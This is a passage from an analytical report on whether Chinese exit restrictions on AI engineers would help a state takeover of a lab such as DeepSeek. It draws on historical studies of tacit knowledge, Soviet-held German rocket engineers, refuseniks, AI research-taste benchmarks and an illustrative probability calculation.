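To measure the effect of the 2026 rules, a researcher would need to compare people the rules restricted with unrestricted people who had been equally likely to leave China. For example, a study could compare engineers on the travel-approval list with unlisted engineers of similar age, education and publication record. If departures fell more among the listed engineers than among the others after May 2026, the difference would be an estimate of the rules' effect. Comparing the change in each group would remove influences that affect both, such as American visa policy.

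The list is secret, so nobody outside the government can compare listed and unlisted engineers. Even with the list, a fair comparison would be difficult. The people on it probably also receive the largest salaries and option grants, so they might have become less likely to leave in 2026 even without the rule. Some unlisted engineers may also hurry abroad because they expect to be added, which would make the rule look more effective than it is.

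The number of people leaving would also be small. If 300 people were on the list and 3% of them would normally move abroad each year, nine would leave. If the rule halved that rate, four or five would leave. A drop of that size could easily happen by chance in a single year, so it would take about three years of data to be reasonably confident that the change was real.

Order 841 is even harder to evaluate because it applies to every Chinese citizen, leaving no unrestricted group in the country to compare against. One could compare people who work on technologies in the export catalogue, such as speech recognition, with people in similar fields that it does not mention. This would work only if researchers know whether the catalogue covers their work, and it is vague enough that many probably do not.

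Publication data will be slow to show any effect of the restrictions. Papers for NeurIPS are submitted in May, so even those presented in December 2026 mostly reflect work from before Order 841 and the reports on travel approval. An engineer who moved to Singapore in October 2026 might not appear with a new employer until the papers of late 2027. Career data also cannot yet show where many younger researchers will settle. China AI Atlas, a website that follows careers through profiles on the paper-review platform OpenReview, counts 1,480 people in its 2025 cohort, compared with 164 in its 2015 cohort. Most of those from recent cohorts who went abroad are still in their first jobs or research posts and will not decide whether to return to China for several years.

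## Historical studies of tacit knowledge and of scientists held in place

Career data cannot show whether researchers who stay in China would teach a new team what they know. The closest evidence comes from sociologists' studies of how laboratories copy one another's equipment, and from historians' studies of scientists whom the Soviet Union brought into the country or would not let out.

### Polanyi's account

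The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and later turned to philosophy. He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", drawing on reflection about everyday skills and his own years in the laboratory rather than on a study. For example, people can recognize a friend's face without being able to list the features they go by. Polanyi thought scientists work in much the same way, attending to a result while relying on many small cues that they do not notice separately.

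The idea also served a political purpose. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Polanyi feared governments would take control of science, as he believed Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done. If part of science exists only in the minds of working researchers, officials cannot seize that part. A ministry that keeps a researcher in the country would still depend on the researcher to use or teach the skill. Polanyi's political motive is a good reason to look for evidence from people who tested the idea.

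The main objection to Polanyi is that he made tacit knowledge too personal. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that an important part of it belongs to communities, and that individuals draw on it by living and working in them, as Taber explains in a review of Collins's 2010 book. If so, a state project that recruited ten engineers from DeepSeek one at a time might not get everything the ten knew as a team. For example, they might have relied on colleagues who habitually checked their results, without thinking of this as a skill.

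### How laboratories copied a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, had begun with the much narrower problem of how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it two years later. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, mainly by asking each for the names of others. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique by whether its laser worked.

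Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They succeeded after visits and telephone calls, or after someone moved between laboratories. Four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a working laser. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

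The difficulty arose partly because the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. A British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

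Collins gave another example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A laser's circuit diagram was correct, but it did not show that the lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work, while someone who had visited a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

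Scientists also held things back. No laboratory reported that a visit had been refused outright, but some hosts showed only part of their equipment, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Holding back in these ways works because visitors who lack the skill do not know what to ask. Collins attributed the secrecy mainly to competition. The most helpful British laboratory, a government defence establishment, was far enough ahead of the universities to have little to fear from them.

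An engineer whom the state has moved to a new project might have a similar motive. Someone who is valuable because only they understand a system becomes less valuable by explaining it, whether or not they resent an exit ban.

Collins acknowledged that his laser builders were not typical scientists. Their field was new and experimental, so gaps in written knowledge were unusually easy to see. Pinch (2013) has questioned some of the examples in Collins's work on tacit knowledge and the conclusions Collins draws from them. The laser study also cannot fully separate what people were unable to write down from what they chose to leave out. One of the Canadian scientists said that a published article was always enough to prove success but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

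The distinction matters to a government because better pay or pressure might get an engineer to reveal information they have deliberately withheld, but neither would help with a detail whose importance the engineer has never noticed. To learn that detail, someone from the new team would have to work beside the engineer long enough to see it.

Such gaps can last a long time even when the scientists on both sides want to close them. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes measurements made in Russia of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them, succeeding in the summer of 1999. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

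### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

In a 1995 paper, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied these ideas to nuclear weapons. They argued that if nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, the remaining documents would not be enough to make one, and engineers would have to reinvent much of the work. They drew on the history of the first bombs, interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and how the technology spread to other countries. MacKenzie reprinted the paper in *Knowing Machines*.

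The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought designing a bomb would be fairly easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. The first plan provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the basic physics was already known, but the staff had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks, shape plutonium and set off many detonators almost simultaneously.

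Decades later, designers still relied on judgement. Their simulation programs had up to a million lines of code, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured yield. One designer tried and failed to write a classified textbook on the subject. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

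Like nuclear tests, large AI training runs are expensive, so a lab can afford few of them, and small experiments do not perfectly predict their results. But engineers can record the loss at every step of a training run, whereas a bomb destroys nearby instruments almost immediately. An AI lab should therefore be able to write down a larger share of what it learns than a weapons lab can.

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists decided to copy it. Even with that description, they needed four years, slightly longer than the original American project, and repeated many of the same calculations and experiments. Missing know-how explains only part of that time, because they also had to build the factories that produced the plutonium.

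A second American laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two bombs failed in 1953. The failures are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they seem, because Livermore had deliberately tried a different nuclear material.

The strongest evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, mostly without help from people who had built a bomb before. The two sociologists acknowledge this. They also concede that simple designs tolerate more error than advanced ones, and that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban. People whose jobs depend on their judgement, including AI engineers, have reasons to call it irreplaceable.

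Dennis concludes more modestly that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. This fits the record better. He also points out that know-how can be built into equipment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

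Losing the researchers would therefore probably delay a state that takes over an AI lab. A two-year delay might be tolerable in a weapons programme that will last for decades, but it would be very damaging in AI, where rivals release better models every few months.

### German rocket engineers in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union first tried to recruit German rocket engineers by persuasion. In 1945, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, Soviet envoys went into the American occupation zone and offered high salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany. Few accepted. The most prominent recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the control system of Germany's long-range V-2 rocket. By October 1946 he was managing several thousand Germans in the Soviet zone, who worked with about 730 Soviet specialists to reconstruct the rocket.

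The offer to stay in Germany did not last. Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers and police put more than 2,500 German specialists from many fields on trains to the Soviet Union, along with about 4,000 relatives. About 300 of the specialists knew about rockets. The foreword to Albring's *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by one of the engineers, says the specialists lived in guarded research camps and had to work.

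The Soviet government mainly wanted the German specialists to help it master the V-2. They were to help compile a full set of documents in Russian, prepare to assemble rockets from German parts and study how to get more thrust from the engine. The government also wanted them to design a much more powerful engine.

The Soviet Union had planned to keep the German rocket specialists apart from its own engineers before they arrived. According to the website RussianSpaceWeb, an order of 31 August 1946 set up a branch of the main Soviet rocket institute to employ the Germans while isolating them from the rest of the institute's work. The branch was on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. Some Germans worked at the institute's main site near Moscow at first, but by early 1948 they had all moved to the island. For security reasons, officials did not let them see Soviet missile designs.

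The Germans contributed most while they still worked on real rockets with Soviet colleagues. Thirteen of them attended the first Soviet V-2 launches in October 1947. The first two rockets flew about 200 kilometres, but one landed 30 kilometres off course and the other 180. Two German specialists, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, were central to solving the problem, and all 13 received a bonus of 15,000 roubles. Another group helped the engine designer Valentin Glushko reproduce and improve the V-2's engine.

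Their influence then declined quickly. When the Soviet copy of the V-2 flew in September 1948, no Germans were present. Gröttrup's team had proposed an improved rocket the year before, with the support of the armaments minister. But Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet missile designer, was working on his own version and opposed the plan, which had already taken some of his engineers. The ministry stopped major work on the German rocket. The Germans went on to design a missile that could carry three tonnes for 3,000 kilometres. Korolev visited the island in 1949 to learn about it, but the government did not build it either. By 1951 most of the Germans were spending their time on sport, gardening and reading.

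The engine group had gone home by September 1950. Most of the others followed in December 1951 and June 1952, and the last twenty, including Gröttrup, in November 1953. Years without access to current projects had probably made it safer to release them.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans mattered. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who had supervised some of them, wrote that they had little influence on the rocket that launched the first satellite, though he had an obvious interest in crediting his own side. Some German writers claim a large influence, mostly because later Soviet rockets resemble German studies. The space historian Asif Siddiqi argues that German technology and expertise were an essential catalyst at the start but had only a marginal effect after 1947, which fits the dates best. Even with German help, building a working rocket took much longer than the Soviet government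 had hoped, according to the security website War on the Rocks.

Soviet engineers learned something from the Germans whom the government held against their will. Pay may help explain why the Germans cooperated. Gröttrup received 7,000 roubles a month, a six-room villa and a car with a driver, while the Soviet engineer Chertok earned 3,000 roubles and lived with his family in two rooms of a shared flat. The record does not show how much more the Germans might have offered if they had come freely.

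It also does not show how much the deportation achieved. Soviet engineers had already learned much of the know-how in Germany, where they worked with the German specialists, many of whom had taken the job willingly. Isolation is probably one reason the Germans contributed less after 1947, but they may also have had less to teach once Soviet factories could build the V-2. German scientists in the Soviet atomic project worked on uranium production and isotope separation, and several won state prizes. This suggests that foreigners could achieve more when they worked on the programme itself.

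A Chinese project that took over DeepSeek would have less reason to isolate the lab's engineers. They are mostly Chinese citizens, they speak the same language as their new colleagues, and nobody expects to send them home to another country. But rivalry could do similar damage. If the project already had a chief scientist with a favourite design, others might ignore the designs of DeepSeek's engineers.

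### Soviet scientists who could not emigrate

The Soviet government also refused to let many of its scientists leave. From the late 1960s, large numbers of Soviet Jews applied to emigrate, and officials often turned down the scientists and engineers among them because they had once had access to secrets. Those refused became known as refuseniks.

Applying to emigrate usually ended a Soviet scientist's career. The electrochemist Veniamin Levich, a corresponding member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, applied in 1972 and lost his senior posts. The authorities let him leave in 1978, and he became a professor at the City College of New York. Alexander Lerner, an expert on control systems, applied in 1971, lost his job and could not leave until 1988. The mathematician Naum Meiman, who had done calculations for nuclear weapons, also left in 1988, about three decades after his secret work had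 ended.

Refusenik scientists in Moscow tried to keep up with their fields by holding a weekly seminar in private flats. In 1974 the authorities detained organisers shortly before a planned international session. Seminars could keep a theorist in touch with new ideas, but they could not replace a laboratory, and they contributed nothing to the state's research programmes.

For years these refusals kept people who had learned secrets away from foreign governments. They also wasted much of the scientists' ability, but mostly because the scientists were dismissed, and a government can refuse travel without dismissing anyone. Nothing in the reports about Chinese AI companies suggests that a researcher who asks to travel and is refused will lose their job.

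The known cases are also unrepresentative, because Western colleagues campaigned for famous refuseniks while scientists who never applied to leave attracted no attention. Many of those who stayed did excellent work. The designers of the Soviet atomic bomb built it while living in a closed town, unable to travel abroad freely. They had high status, ample resources and a goal that many of them believed in. People who are restricted from leaving can therefore still work willingly, at least when they have other reasons to do the work.

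An engineer at a private AI lab might lack those reasons. The bomb designers had joined a state project, but the engineer chose a company, perhaps for its research culture or stock options, and a takeover could remove both.

### What a successor project would need from an AI lab

A project that took over an AI lab would need five things.

| What it needs | How it could get it | What could still be missing |
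|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the files | How to train the next model |
| Code | Copy the company's repositories | Settings that work only on the lab's own chips and network |
| Data | Copy the datasets and the programs that filter them | Why the lab left some material out |
| Experiment records | Copy the logs, measurements and reports | Ideas that nobody tested or wrote up |
| Unwritten judgement | Work with the staff, or relearn it by experiment | Whatever the staff withhold or do not know they know |

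DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model but not the training data or the full training code. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing data and code. A government that took over DeepSeek could instead copy both from the company's servers.

DeepSeek's R1 paper also describes two approaches that failed. One scored each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and the other searched through many possible continuations. Publishing these failures can save other labs some time, but the company's internal records presumably contain many more, along with the measurements that would let a new team judge whether an idea was bad or just badly tested.

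Exit bans do nothing to secure the first four items, because the state can copy files whether or not their authors are in the country. It should act quickly, though, since staff who expect a takeover could delete records or stop keeping them. Exit bans matter for the last item, and for keeping staff available to help find things in the files. A large lab may have thousands of old experiments with names that only the person who ran them understands.

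Engineers need judgement most when the records do not cover a decision. They may have to decide, for example, whether an improvement in a small model will still work in one a hundred times larger. An engineer who has made that decision ten times could explain parts of it but might not notice every cue they use, much as the laser builders did not realise that the length of a wire mattered.

### Whether AI systems can replace the missing judgement

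AI systems could reduce the unwritten part of a lab's knowledge. An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments usually leaves a written record of its instructions, results and often its reasons, so more of the lab's work is in files that a new team can copy. AI systems can also choose experiments themselves, which could help the new team rediscover what the old team will not share.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the ability to choose experiments. They created eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and adjusting existing models. An AI model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task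 was the standard for comparison.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

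These results are strong evidence that a successor project could relearn some of what departing engineers knew. A team with good records and a model like this could rerun doubtful experiments in days, for a small fraction of what human researchers would cost.

But the experts in the comparison were new to the task and had spent between four and 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. An engineer who has worked on DeepSeek's models for three years knows things about those models that no outside expert would, and TasteVal did not test AI systems against anyone like that. A model that beats a skilled newcomer might still take weeks to find something the engineer could explain in five minutes.

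The tasks also suited quick experiments, because each ran on a single chip and had a clear score that was fast to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. A successor project would face worse conditions, because some problems appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. Relearning how to handle those problems means paying for large runs that may fail.

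The models also had weaknesses in judgement. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 final submissions that the study classified contained a component new to the research literature. This lack of novelty matters less for a handover than for original research, since the new team mainly needs to recover what the old one had already found, but it matters more if the old team's advantage came from an unpublished invention.

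TasteVal did not test which problems are worth working on. A separate benchmark with a similar name, TASTE, comes closer to testing this. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals and built 92 comparisons from their answers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed, and it covers only safety research.

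Before the researchers discussed their scores, their ratings predicted other researchers' choices barely better than chance. If experts on AI training disagree as much about what to try next, a new project would lose less by replacing one expert's preferences with another's, but it would have more trouble telling whether a reluctant expert's advice was honest.

A Chinese state project might not have the best models, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but this may not matter for long. If the project's models were six months behind and the recent trend held, they would now be about 0.6 times as efficient as the human standard and would match it in about two and a half months.

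AI systems have probably already made a lab's unwritten knowledge less important for small experiments that can be scored quickly. They have reduced its importance less for very large training runs and for decisions about what to pursue. The part that only people can supply will likely keep shrinking, but a handover in 2026 would still go much better with the lab's engineers than without them. A foreign lab also gains less from hiring one of those engineers as AI improves, because it too can use AI to rediscover their methods.

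### An example with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how an exit ban could help or harm a handover. Suppose a lab's training process has ten steps that nobody has fully written down, and the new project needs all ten. Two people know each step, 20 in all. Each is still in the country with probability 0.8 and, if present, cooperates with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

The chance that a particular person is both present and cooperative is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Two people know each step, so the chance that the project gets neither is 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19, and the chance that it gets at least one is about 0.81. The chance that all ten steps are covered is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12%.

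If an exit ban raises presence to 0.95 and cooperation stays the same, the chance of covering all ten steps rises to 30%. If the ban also makes people resentful and cooperation falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 4%, even though more of the people are present.

The last two columns of the table each change one assumption. In one, all 20 people make the same choice, so either everyone present cooperates or nobody does. In the other, they decide independently again, but AI systems rediscover each missing step with probability 0.5.

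| Situation | Each step covered | All ten covered | All ten, if everyone makes the same choice | All ten, if AI can recover missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban: presence 0.8, cooperation 0.7 | 81% | 12% | 47% | 36% |
| Ban, cooperation unchanged: 0.95 and 0.7 | 89% | 30% | 68% | 56% |
| Ban, cooperation falls: 0.95 and 0.5 | 72% | 4% | 49% | 23% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently. If they all make the same choice, a ban that lowers cooperation to 0.5 slightly helps the project instead of hurting it. Real colleagues would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they talk to each other and might follow a respected leader who decides to help or refuse. A government might gain more by winning over someone like Liang Wenfeng than by stopping 20 engineers at the airport.

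Requiring all ten steps is also strict, because a competent team could probably work out one missing step for itself. With the original figures, the chance of covering at least nine is about 40%. If four people knew each step, the chance of covering all ten would rise to 68% without a ban and 45% with a ban that reduced cooperation to 0.5.

The calculation treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, whereas Collins's laser scientists gave partial help. It also assumes that the new team listens, which the Soviet rocket designers eventually stopped doing. It leaves out time, although an engineer who refuses in the first month may give in after a year, when the knowledge is worth less. The value of 0.8 for presence without a ban may also be too low, since most Chinese AI researchers already seem to stay in the country.

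If people act independently and an exit ban raises presence from 0.8 to 0.95, the project is worse off whenever cooperation falls from 0.7 to below about 0.59. Nobody has measured how much an exit ban changes an AI researcher's willingness to help. The deported Germans kept working, with high pay and bonuses, which suggests that people may resent being held and still do the work. But they had little choice of employer, while an AI engineer under an exit ban could still resign and join another Chinese company.
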